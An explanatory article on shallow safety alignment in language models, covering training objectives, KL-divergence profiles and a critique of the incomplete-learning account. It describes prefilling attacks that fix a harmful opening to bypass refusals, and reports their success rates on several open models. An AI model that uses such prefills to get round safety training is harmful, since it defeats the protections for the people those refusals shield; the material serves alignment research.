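# Incomplete learning as an explanation of shallow alignment in language models

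## How alignment training changes next-token probabilities

A safety-trained language model has shallow alignment when training has strongly changed the likely first words of its responses but changed the later words only slightly. One proposed explanation, incomplete learning, is that the training signal is strong at the start of a response and weakens further in, so training stops before the later words have changed as intended. Rival explanations attribute shallow alignment to the model's tendency to continue confidently whatever it has begun, to how early a response becomes harmful or harmless, or to situations missing from the training data. All of these explanations concern probabilities and the size of training updates.

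### Tokens, logits and probabilities

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. At each step it has a context, meaning the prompt together with the part of the response written so far. From the context a neural network computes one number $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary, called the token's logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

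$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. The software running the model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the context and repeats the computation.

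The probability of a whole response is the product of these next-token probabilities. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_t$ for the response token at position $t$ (counting from 1), $y_{<t}$ for the response tokens before it, and $\theta$ for the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Then

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.05, 0.9 and 0.99 has a probability of about 0.045, the product of the three. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum with one term per position, so it makes sense to ask how much each position contributes to training.

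A base model is a language model before alignment training. Developers train it on a very large body of text to minimize the language-modeling loss, which is the negative log-probability of each token given the tokens before it. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. For example, it might follow the prompt "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about other capitals (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Alignment training turns the base model into an aligned model, which answers ordinary requests and refuses harmful ones.

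### Three objectives

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on example responses that somebody else wrote. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations of good answers; the resulting dataset had about 13,000 training prompts. Today other language models write much of this material. The loss on one example is the sum of its token log-losses, and training minimizes the average of this sum over the dataset:

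$$L_{\text{SFT}}(x, y) = -\log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x, y_1) - \cdots - \log \pi_\theta(y_T \mid x, y_{<T})$$

This is the language-modeling loss again. The main difference, as Lambert notes, is that developers mask the prompt so that the model learns to predict responses and not users' questions. In safety training, $x$ is typically a harmful request and $y$ a refusal, and every token of the refusal has the same weight in the sum.

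Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on responses that the model itself produces during training. First, people compare responses to the same prompt (Ouyang and colleagues showed labelers between four and nine at a time), and developers fit a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred response the higher score. Then the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability toward the responses that score well. Because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgment, a language model can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore add a penalty for moving far from a fixed reference model, and they measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same vocabulary it is

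$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

Suppose that in some context an aligned model gives a refusal word a probability of 0.9 and all other words a combined 0.1, while the base model gives 0.2 and 0.8. The KL divergence of the aligned model from the base model is $0.9\ln(4.5) + 0.1\ln(0.125)$, or about 1.15. If the aligned model gives the word 0.97 and the base model gives it 0.95, the divergence is only about 0.005. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it isn't symmetric, so swapping the models in the first example gives 1.36. Computing it separately at each position of a response is the main way to find where alignment training has changed a model.

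With the penalty included, the RLHF objective is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over prompts $x$ from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and over responses $y$ sampled from the model, $r$ is the reward, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The reference is now usually the SFT model, as it was for Ouyang and colleagues, so the penalty keeps the model near the point where reinforcement learning began, which already differs from the base model. Descriptions of RLHF often give the base model as the reference instead. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application, did penalize distance from the original language model.

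*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes how PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used to train InstructGPT, commonly assigns reward and penalty within a response. The last token receives the reward for the whole response, while every token receives a penalty proportional to the difference between its log-probabilities under the current and reference models.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes both the separate reward model and the sampling during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the RLHF objective above, whose best possible solution has a known form: the reference probability of each response times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that for the reward gives $\beta$ times the log-ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison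 of two responses to the same prompt the extra term cancels. What remains is a logistic loss on stored pairs, each with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. Write $\rho(y)$ for the log-ratio of a response $y$, which is $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ minus $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The loss on one pair is then

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_w) - \beta\rho(y_l)\big)$$

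where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, and training minimizes the average over all pairs. When training starts from the reference model, both log-ratios are zero and the loss on every pair is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, trained on pairs of a safe and an unsafe response with $\beta$ at 0.1. With that setting, suppose training raises the log-probability of the safe response by 2 and lowers that of the unsafe one by 3. The bracket becomes 0.5 and the loss falls to 0.47.

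Lowering the log-probability of the safe response by 3 and the unsafe response's by 8 gives the same loss, even though the safe response becomes less likely. Lambert reports that DPO often lowers both probabilities in practice. Of the three methods, only SFT minimizes the plain language-modeling loss. RLHF maximizes a score for complete responses, and DPO widens the margin between two of them. An argument about how the language-modeling loss behaves at late positions therefore applies directly to SFT, but extending it to RLHF or DPO takes further steps.

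The methods also differ in whose text they train on. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) distinguishes offline data, which is fixed in advance, from online data, which the model generates as it trains. SFT and standard DPO are offline, while PPO is online. For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues describe sampling both responses from the reference model and having people label them, but developers often take pairs from elsewhere. For Olmo 3, an open model, the preferred responses came from a large Qwen model and the rejected ones from a very small one. The source of the text determines which contexts the model trains on. If a model almost never opens a response in a certain way during RLHF, it gets almost no training on what should follow that opening.

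Leading models in 2026 go through many more stages than these. Lambert describes recipes in which developers train about ten specialist models and then distill them into one. But most work on shallow alignment uses open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, including Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, and analyzes the three objectives above.

### From a loss to an update

Training changes the parameters in small steps. The gradient of a loss is the list of its partial derivatives, one for each parameter, and each derivative is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Each step of gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a small number $\eta$, the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameters. The parameters therefore barely move where the gradient is close to zero.

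The gradient for one token can be worked out in two lines. If the correct next token is $y$, its log-loss in terms of the logits is

$$\ell = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Differentiating with respect to the logit $z_i$, the first term gives $-1$ when $i$ is the correct token and 0 otherwise, and the second gives $e^{z_i}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is the softmax probability $p_i$. So

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbf{1}[i = y]$$

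The gradient is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a one-hot target, which has 1 for the correct token and 0 for all the others. In *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) treat this difference as the essential part of any SFT loss, because it determines which distribution the updates push the model toward.

If the vocabulary has two tokens and the correct one has probability $p$, the gradient is $(p-1,\, 1-p)$ and its norm (length) is $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$. The last column of the table shows what a single step with $\eta = 1$ would do if it changed the logits directly. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) also uses this simplification for a single token.

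| Probability of the correct token | Log-loss | Gradient | Norm | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.00 | (−0.95, 0.95) | 1.34 | 0.26 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | (−0.50, 0.50) | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.014 | 0.9902 |

The gradient for the unlikely token is 95 times as long as the gradient for the likely one. A larger vocabulary changes little. The norm then ranges from about $1-p$, when the remaining probability is spread over many wrong tokens, to $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)$, when it is all on one.

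These gradients are with respect to the logits, but training adjusts the parameters. By the chain rule, the parameter gradient is the logit gradient multiplied by the sensitivity of the logits to the parameters. A tiny logit gradient therefore gives a tiny parameter gradient unless that sensitivity is very large, so theoretical arguments on this subject usually assume an upper bound on it.

The network also has no separate parameters for position 1 and position 200. The same parameters produce the logits at every position, and the update for a response adds up the gradients from all of them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives a formula for the consequence. When a model takes one small step on a context $x$ with target $y$, its log-probabilities in some other context $x'$ change by approximately

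$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot \mid x') \approx -\eta\, \mathcal{A}(x')\, \mathcal{K}(x', x)\, \mathcal{G}(x, y)$$

The last factor, $\mathcal{G}$, is the difference between prediction and target derived above. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how strongly the two contexts are coupled through the shared parameters, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. Because of this coupling, a training step that raises the probability of a refusal at position 1 may also change the predictions at position 50. The model's behavior at a late position may therefore change even if the gradient there is weak. The change also depends on the strength of the coupling, which has to be measured.

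RLHF and DPO still use the softmax gradient, but multiply it by a weight. *GVPO* (2025) writes the gradients of several methods as weighted sums of the gradients of $\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$. In SFT, the weight is always 1. In DPO, the preferred and rejected responses have weights of equal size and opposite sign, which shrink as the model learns to separate the pair correctly. For RLHF, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) derives a weight equal to the reward minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio between the current and reference models. In DPO and RLHF, a token's influence therefore depends on both its own probability and a judgment about the response it belongs to.

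### Prefilling and attack success rate

Researchers use KL divergence to compare next-token distributions, and prefilling to see how a model behaves late in a response. In prefilling, they fix the first tokens of the response and let the model continue from there. These tokens may be a refusal or the start of a harmful answer. A harmful opening puts the aligned model in a context it would seldom reach on its own, which lets researchers separate the effect of training at the first position from its effect at later ones.

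The usual score for such tests is the attack success rate. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) ran models on the 330 harmful instructions of HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark covering 11 kinds of misuse, and had GPT-4 judge whether each output was harmful. They call the share of harmful outputs the attack success rate when someone interferes with the model, for instance by prefilling, and the harmfulness rate otherwise. The score depends on the prompts and the judge. Kumar and colleagues used the smaller GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and because of such differences, a gap of a few points between papers means little.

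None of the three objectives singles out the start of a response. The SFT loss for a 200-token refusal has 200 equally weighted terms, the RLHF reward scores the complete response, and each log-ratio in DPO sums over all the tokens of a response. Yet Qi and colleagues found that aligned and base models differ most at the first few positions. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) ask why training on an entire refusal should change mostly its beginning.

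## What shallow alignment is and how it is measured

Qi and colleagues call safety alignment shallow when training changes mainly the first few tokens of a response, enough to produce a basic refusal. A deeply aligned model can return to a refusal after a harmful start to its response.

An extreme case shows how a model could look safe with no training beyond the first token. Let $h$ be a harmful answer to the prompt $x$, $h_1$ its first token and $h_{>1}$ the rest. The probability of the whole answer is

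$$\pi(h \mid x) = \pi(h_1 \mid x)\,\pi(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Qi and colleagues point out that training could push the first factor to 0 and leave the second at 1. The model would then never write this answer on its own, but it would always complete it if someone else supplied $h_1$.

Lyu and colleagues formally define shallow alignment using two thresholds. Before position $t_1$, the aligned model closely matches the alignment data. After position $t_2$, it stays within a small distance of the base model. The definition only requires that some $t_2$ exist, so even a $t_2$ at the very end of the response would satisfy it. The definition becomes informative when $t_2$ is small, which has to be established by measurement.

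### The evidence from Llama-2 and Gemma

Qi and colleagues compared two aligned models with their base models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5-Turbo write a harmful answer to each HEx-PHI instruction. Then they gave the same answers to the aligned and the base model and computed, at each position $k$,

$$D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{aligned}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<k})\big)$$

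The KL profile is this divergence plotted against $k$. The text in this test comes from a third model, not from either of the two being compared. At position 1, the context is only the harmful prompt, and the aligned model assigns high probability to a refusal. From position 2 on, the context also contains the start of a harmful answer, so the profile measures how much of the effect of training remains once a response has begun harmfully. For both pairs of models, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

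A second experiment shows why such a small change can be enough. Aligned models begin their refusals with very few distinct phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the HEx-PHI prompts, and an aligned Gemma model began with "I am unable" on 96.7%. Qi and colleagues prefilled the base models' responses with openings like these, and the table gives the share of outputs that were harmful.

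| Fixed opening | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

With no fixed opening, the aligned models scored 0% and 2.1%. So starting the response with a few words of refusal makes a base model almost as safe as an aligned one, presumably because people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" seldom go on to help. GPT-4 rated each output from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful, so partly harmful or muddled answers were classed as safe.

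This experiment shows that training can make a base model refuse by changing only its first few words, but not that training took this shortcut. The evidence for that is the KL profile and the model's behavior when its first words are harmful. Qi and colleagues prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat with the first tokens of the harmful answers. Without prefilling, none of its outputs were harmful. With 5 tokens prefilled, 42.1% were harmful, and the rate rose to 51.5% at 10 tokens and 57.0% at 40. It then fell to about 48% at 80 and 160 tokens.

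Most of the rise comes within the first five tokens, as the definition predicts. The rate never approaches 100%, but that doesn't by itself show that training added protection at later positions. A perfectly shallow model would behave like its base model after the same opening, and a base model may also go off topic or write something too vague to score 5. The right comparison is therefore the base model's rate on the same openings.

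### Missing training contexts

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to data coverage, meaning which contexts the training data contains. People writing examples for supervised fine-tuning don't naturally write responses that start to comply with a harmful request and then refuse. In RLHF, a model that reliably opens with a refusal receives almost no penalty for what it would write after a harmful opening. If it opened harmfully once in 1,000 attempts, 10,000 responses to harmful prompts would give it only about ten chances to learn to recover.

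Preference pairs for DPO are a partial exception. The rejected response can be a complete harmful answer, in which case training also lowers the probability of harmful text at late positions. But neither response in an ordinary pair starts with harmful text and then switches to a refusal.

This hypothesis can explain why a model behaves much like its base model after a harmful opening, since training never covered that context. But supervised fine-tuning covers every word of a refusal, so the hypothesis can't explain why the late words change little. Incomplete learning is a different claim, that training reached these positions but didn't change them enough.

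If missing contexts are the cause, adding them should raise the divergence at late positions. The divergence did rise there when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on recovery data, examples in which a response begins harmfully and then turns to a refusal. But a refusal is very unlikely after a harmful opening, so these examples also produce large gradients late in the response. The result therefore also fits an explanation based on weak training signals.

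### Reading a KL profile

The profile depends on the text used to compute it. Low divergence at position 50 of a harmful answer means that the aligned model is about as likely as the base model to continue the answer. At position 50 of a refusal, it may only mean that the base model had nothing left to learn there, since a base model that has begun to refuse usually keeps refusing.

Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured the probability that the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assigned to each next token. This probability rose sharply after the first few positions and then leveled off, for both refusals and harmful answers. Base models are thus fairly confident late in a response, whether it refuses or complies. If shallowness is defined only by distance from the base model, both cases count as shallow,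 although only the harmful one is a safety problem. Prefilling the response with a harmful opening can distinguish them because it tests behavior directly.

The size of the divergence can mislead as well. Suppose that after a harmful opening the base model has a 0.1% chance of turning to a refusal at each position, and that training raises this to 5%. If the relative probabilities of all other tokens stay the same, the KL divergence at each position is

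$$0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.001} + 0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.999} \approx 0.15$$

That would look flat on a plot whose first values are above 1. But over 40 positions, the chance of turning to a refusal at some point is $1 - 0.95^{40}$, or 87%, compared with 4% for the base model. A small change can therefore matter a lot if it recurs at every position and has a lasting effect.

KL divergence can also be large when the meaning stays the same, because it compares the probabilities of tokens and not their meanings. If the base model writes "cannot" with probability 0.95 and "can't" with probability 0.05, and training swaps the two probabilities, the divergence is 2.65 even though the meaning is the same.

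The KL divergence between aligned and base models falls with token position on general instructions as well as on harmful prompts. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had aligned models answer 1,000 varied instructions, always choosing the most probable token, and then checked how the base model ranked each chosen token in the same context. For Llama-2-7B, the base model ranked the token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The chosen token's average rank was below 5 soon after position 5, and the base model's probability for it came close to 1 near the end of the response.

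The models themselves generated these responses, and most of the instructions had nothing to do with harm. Part of the decline in any KL profile is therefore probably a property of ordinary language, because a longer preceding text leaves fewer likely continuations under either model. Attributing the slope of a profile on harmful prompts to safety training requires comparing it with a profile on benign prompts.

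Differences in response length also make the curve harder to interpret. The average at position 200 can include only responses with at least 200 tokens. If longer responses tend to be of a particular kind, such as detailed answers rather than refusals, the later part of the curve describes a different sample from the earlier part.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Lin and colleagues collected their measurements to test a different idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis. Zhou and colleagues proposed it in 2023 along with LIMA, a model they aligned with only about 1,000 examples. According to the hypothesis, a model gets its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and alignment mainly teaches it which format to use when responding to people.

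The token rankings fit this well. Words that carried information, such as the name of a dog breed in an answer about dogs, mostly appeared where the two models agreed. The tokens that training promoted were largely stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here". They also included words of refusal and caution, such as "cannot" and "sorry".

If alignment adds so little, a good prompt might replace it. Lin and colleagues gave base models a system prompt and three example answers in the style of an assistant. In their evaluation, strong base models prompted this way matched or beat the aligned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-70B. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024), base models given examples and hints about content produced answers that resembled those of aligned models as closely as the aligned models' answers resembled each other. In *Extracting and Understanding the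 Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025), researchers isolated the superficial part of alignment in a small add-on, which restored 88% of the effect when attached to a model that had lost its alignment.

Qi and colleagues regard their results as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, but that hypothesis is about what training teaches, whereas shallow alignment is about where in a response the probabilities change. A model that had learned only to be polite in every sentence would be superficially aligned, though its changes would run through the whole response. If training taught a model to judge chess positions, which it could not do before, and the model gave its verdict in its first word, the change would be shallow in position but not superficial.

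The hypothesis also fits reasoning less well than style. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) argues that the reasoning ability models gain in later training may be less superficial than the earlier findings suggest. *The Imitation Game* (2026) applied Lin and colleagues' ranking method to math and reasoning tasks and found that GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, shifted far fewer tokens than supervised fine-tuning did. Much of the shift under fine-tuning seemed to concern what to say and how to present it.

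### Safety depth as a refusal position

*Safety Alignment Depth in Large Language Models* (Kao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses "depth" in another sense. Its safety depth is the position in a response at which the model refuses, which developers choose by where they place the refusal in training examples. Qi and colleagues use "depth" to mean how far into a response the finished model's probabilities differ from the base model's.

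The theory treats the language model as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with probabilities that depend only on the current state. Some states are refusals and others are not. Each training step $t$ adds a correction $\alpha\gamma^t B$ to the matrix of transition probabilities. The matrix $B$ raises the probability of staying in a refusal state and lowers the probability of leaving it, $\alpha$ is a learning rate, and $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1, makes each correction smaller than the one before. The main theorem gives conditions under which a refusal becomes almost impossible to leave. If $\alpha$ is large enough, the probability of leaving falls to at most $\delta$ once the number of steps $T$ satisfies

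$$T > \frac{\log(\delta(1-\gamma))}{\log\gamma} - 1$$

With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, that takes 65 steps. In an example from the paper, the probability of staying in the refusal state rises from 0.70 to 0.77 after one step and 0.84 after two. If the corrections kept accumulating, the probability would exceed 1 at the sixth step, so Kao and colleagues rescale the matrix in their numerical experiments.

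The $t$ in the factor $\gamma^t$ counts training steps, not positions in a response, so the factor does not describe the fading signal in the incomplete-learning account. The theorem assumes that corrections shrink as training goes on and has no bearing on whether the training signal is weaker at position 200 than at position 1.

The analysis also assumes that once a model has refused, it keeps refusing. This is plausible when nobody interferes with the response, as the base models' behavior after a refusal opening suggests, but it fails when somebody alters the response midway. Lyu and colleagues inserted short harmful passages into refusals by Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B-it, and more than 75% of the continuations were harmful. They conclude that depth alone is an incomplete goal, because a model can keep refusing for many tokens and still follow a harmful passage that appears later.

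Kao and colleagues tested their approach on small models, with another small model as the judge. For Gemma 2B, the average safety score was 0.35 without alignment, 0.42 with refusals at the start of the training examples, and 0.46 with recovery data like Qi and colleagues'. It reached 0.61 when they rotated the order of the phrases in the examples, so that the refusal appeared in different places. The version presented at NeurIPS 2025, *Safety Depth in Large Language Models*, extends the gains to six models and reports that combining more models in an ensemble can make up for shallower alignment in each. Neither finding explains why standard training leaves alignment shallow.

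### Results on newer models

The original measurements come from models released in 2023 and 2024. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the KL measurement on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, with HEx-PHI prompts. The divergence again declined, from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 at late ones. The late value is still well above the 0.15 per position that was enough to stop most harmful continuations in the calculation above. Whether the remaining divergence protects the model depends on which tokens it affects.

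Prefilling results suggest that shallow alignment provides little protection. The table compares Bach and colleagues' results, all for models without their proposed fix, with those of Qi and colleagues and Lyu and colleagues.

| Model | Fixed harmful opening | Harmful outputs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40 tokens | 57.0% | Qi and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, with further refusal training | 25 tokens | 75.3% | Lyu and colleagues |
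| Llama-2-7B-Chat, with further refusal training | 100 tokens | 84.3% | Lyu and colleagues |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | full target sequence | 23.0% | Bach and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4 tokens | 47.5% | Bach and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | full target sequence | 90.1% | Bach and colleagues |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | full target sequence | 85.9% | Bach and colleagues |
| Qwen-3-8B | full target sequence | 96.1% | Bach and colleagues |

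Llama-2-7B-Chat scores 23.0% in one paper and 57.0% in another, so the absolute numbers depend as much on the test as on the model. The papers use different openings and differ in other parts of the setup. For example, Qi and colleagues left out the system prompt because omitting it generally raises the rate. Comparisons within a single paper are more reliable, and in Bach and colleagues' tests all three newer models did far worse than Llama-2. This doesn't prove that their alignment is shallower, because a more capable model may continue a harmful opening more competently, making its output more likely to count as harmful.

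*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) finds the same weakness across a large and varied set of recent models with public parameters, and describes it as systematic. *Any-Depth Alignment* likewise reports that models refuse well at the start of a response but lose this protection once a harmful continuation is underway.

As of late 2026, the behavioral finding is well supported for open models, including ones released in 2025. The evidence from KL profiles is more limited and comes mostly from small models. Computing a profile requires the next-token probabilities of both the aligned model and its base model, and companies seldom publish these for their leading models. Outside researchers therefore can't check whether alignment in those models is shallow in the same sense.

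A KL profile also need not decline from the first token. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes a training method for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. The trained model's divergence from the base model stayed high throughout the response on safety prompts and stayed low on general prompts. This contrast is more informative than high divergence on safety prompts alone, because a model that had changed everywhere would show high divergence on both.

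The model in *ShallowDefend* (2026) first writes an assessment of the request and then a token that records its decision. The divergence between the models with and without the new training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision token, several tokens into the response, and then faded. In an ordinary refusal, the decision falls on the first few words, so a divergence that declines from the start can't show whether training acts most strongly on early positions or on decisions.

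## The claim that the training signal fades with position

KL profiles show where alignment training changed a model, but not why the change is smaller at later positions. Bach and colleagues propose a cause. They argue that training a model to predict one token after another inevitably weakens the training signal at later positions, whichever alignment method developers use. Their argument has five premises:

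1. SFT, RLHF and DPO share one sequential loss, a sum of log-loss terms with one term per token.
2. Early tokens have short dependency chains in this loss. Later tokens depend on a longer context, which dilutes their gradients.
3. Early tokens influence all later predictions, so the parameters affecting early positions collect gradient from many loss terms. Late tokens contribute only to their own prediction.
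4. Late positions therefore get weak gradients.
5. Learning there stays incomplete, and the model keeps the base model's preferences.

Bach and colleagues express parts of this in three formulas. The first is the gradient magnitude at position $t$:

$$\text{GradMag}(t) = \left\| \frac{\partial}{\partial \theta} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right\|_2$$

This is the length of the parameter gradient from a single position's loss term. If the fourth premise is right, this length falls as $t$ grows.

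The second formula concerns the effect of one position on another. At each position the network computes a list of numbers called the hidden state, which later positions can draw on. With $h_i$ for the hidden state at position $i$, the influence of position $i$ on a later position $t$ is

$$\text{Influence}(i \to t) = \left\| \frac{\partial \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\partial h_i} \right\|_2$$

The third formula adds up what Bach and colleagues call alignment error. They take $\epsilon_i$, the KL divergence of the aligned model from the base model at position $i$, and weight it by influence:

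$$\text{Error}(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \epsilon_i \cdot \text{Influence}(i \to t)$$

The idea is that a bad start affects everything after it, while the later positions have had too little training to correct course.

The argument first appeared in a preprint in November 2025. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, the version by Bach, Nguyen and colleagues published at the AAAI conference in 2026, keeps the premises and all three formulas. It leaves out "direct supervision", which the preprint's introduction gives as another reason for strong early gradients. In SFT every position has its own target token, so direct supervision can't favor the early positions.

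### Whether the three methods share a loss

The first premise is false as written. Bach and colleagues give the SFT loss for all three methods, but they say in their own appendix that RLHF and DPO have different objectives.

A weaker premise would be enough for much of the argument. All three methods change the model through gradients of token log-probabilities, each multiplied by some weight $w_t$:

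$$\text{update} \;\propto\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

In SFT and DPO, the weight on the gradient of a token's log-probability doesn't depend on the token's position in the response. If that gradient shrank with position for reasons built into the network, the training signal would fade with position in both methods.

In RLHF the weights depend on the reward and the algorithm, and they can remove the signal for reasons unrelated to position. *ShallowDefend* used GRPO, which samples several responses to the same prompt, 16 in this case, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When all 16 made the same decision and earned the same reward, every score equaled the average, so the group contributed no gradient at any position. Even if the log-probabilities had large gradients throughout those responses, the model would have learned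 nothing from the reward.

### Distance and gradient paths

The second premise would be plausible for a recurrent network, an older kind that reads a text one token at a time and carries what it has read from one step to the next in a single state. A gradient from position 50 must pass back through every intermediate step to reach position 1. If each step shrinks the gradient by 10%, only about 0.5% is left after 50 steps. Attention shortens the route by letting the network read earlier positions directly. Kerg, Kanuparthi and colleagues (2020) proved in *Untangling tradeoffs between recurrence and self-attention in neural networks* that adding self-attention to recurrent networks mitigates vanishing gradients over long distances.

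Llama, Gemma and Qwen are transformers, which have no recurrence. In each layer of a transformer, attention gives every position a weighted average of information from itself and all earlier positions. Information from position 1 can therefore reach position 200 in a single step, and the gradient can return the same way. The number of layers limits the length of any path, and Llama-2-7B has 32 layers whether the context holds 50 tokens or 500.

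The idea of dilution is partly right, though. The attention weights at a position add up to 1, so the average weight is 0.05 with 20 tokens in the context and 0.005 with 200. A typical earlier token may therefore have less effect on a late prediction and receive less gradient from it. But the total gradient from the late loss term need not shrink, because gradient also flows to all the other tokens in the context and through the computation at the late position itself.

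The positions that Bach and colleagues compare are also close together. Their KL plots stop at about position 20, and "later positions" in their counts means position 15 onward. If a prompt with its formatting takes 60 tokens, the context grows from 60 tokens at position 1 to 78 at position 19, an increase of 30%. Over the same positions, the KL divergence falls by about 70%, from roughly 1.8 to 0.5. A mechanism based on context length would have to be very sensitive to length to produce that drop.

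### Shared parameters and gradients from later losses

The third premise is correct that, during generation, the first words of a response influence all later ones. But it also refers to parameters affecting early positions, although a transformer uses the same parameters at every position. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, mention one exception, trained position embeddings, which some models such as GPT-2 have. Llama and Qwen models encode position with a fixed rotation that has no trained parameters.

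The premise makes better sense as a claim about computations. The hidden state behind an early prediction also feeds into later predictions, so later losses send gradient back through it. Wu and colleagues separate these contributions by pretending that each position has its own copy $\theta_i$ of the parameters. With $\ell_j$ for the loss at position $j$, the full gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

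For a response of three tokens, the sum has six terms:

| Computation predicting | Loss on token 1 | Loss on token 2 | Loss on token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| token 1 | own loss | later loss | later loss |
| token 2 | none | own loss | later loss |
| token 3 | none | none | own loss |

The third premise is about the rows, where the computation for token 1 receives gradient from three losses and the computation for token 3 from only one. $\text{GradMag}(t)$, however, is the length of the sum down a column, because it differentiates one loss term with respect to all the shared parameters. The column for the loss on token 3 has three entries, and the column for the loss on token 1 has one. The number of entries doesn't determine which gradient is larger, since entries differ in size and can cancel. But the asymmetry between rows gives no reason to expect $\text{GradMag}(t)$ to fall with position,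 as the fourth premise requires.

The asymmetry changes slowly even between rows of the table. In a 200-token response, the computation for token 1 receives gradient from 200 losses and the computation for token 20 from 181, a difference of less than 10%. The claim that late tokens contribute only to their own prediction is strictly true only of the last token. The table leaves out the computations over the prompt, which receive gradient from the loss on every response token, so by this reasoning the prompt should benefit most.

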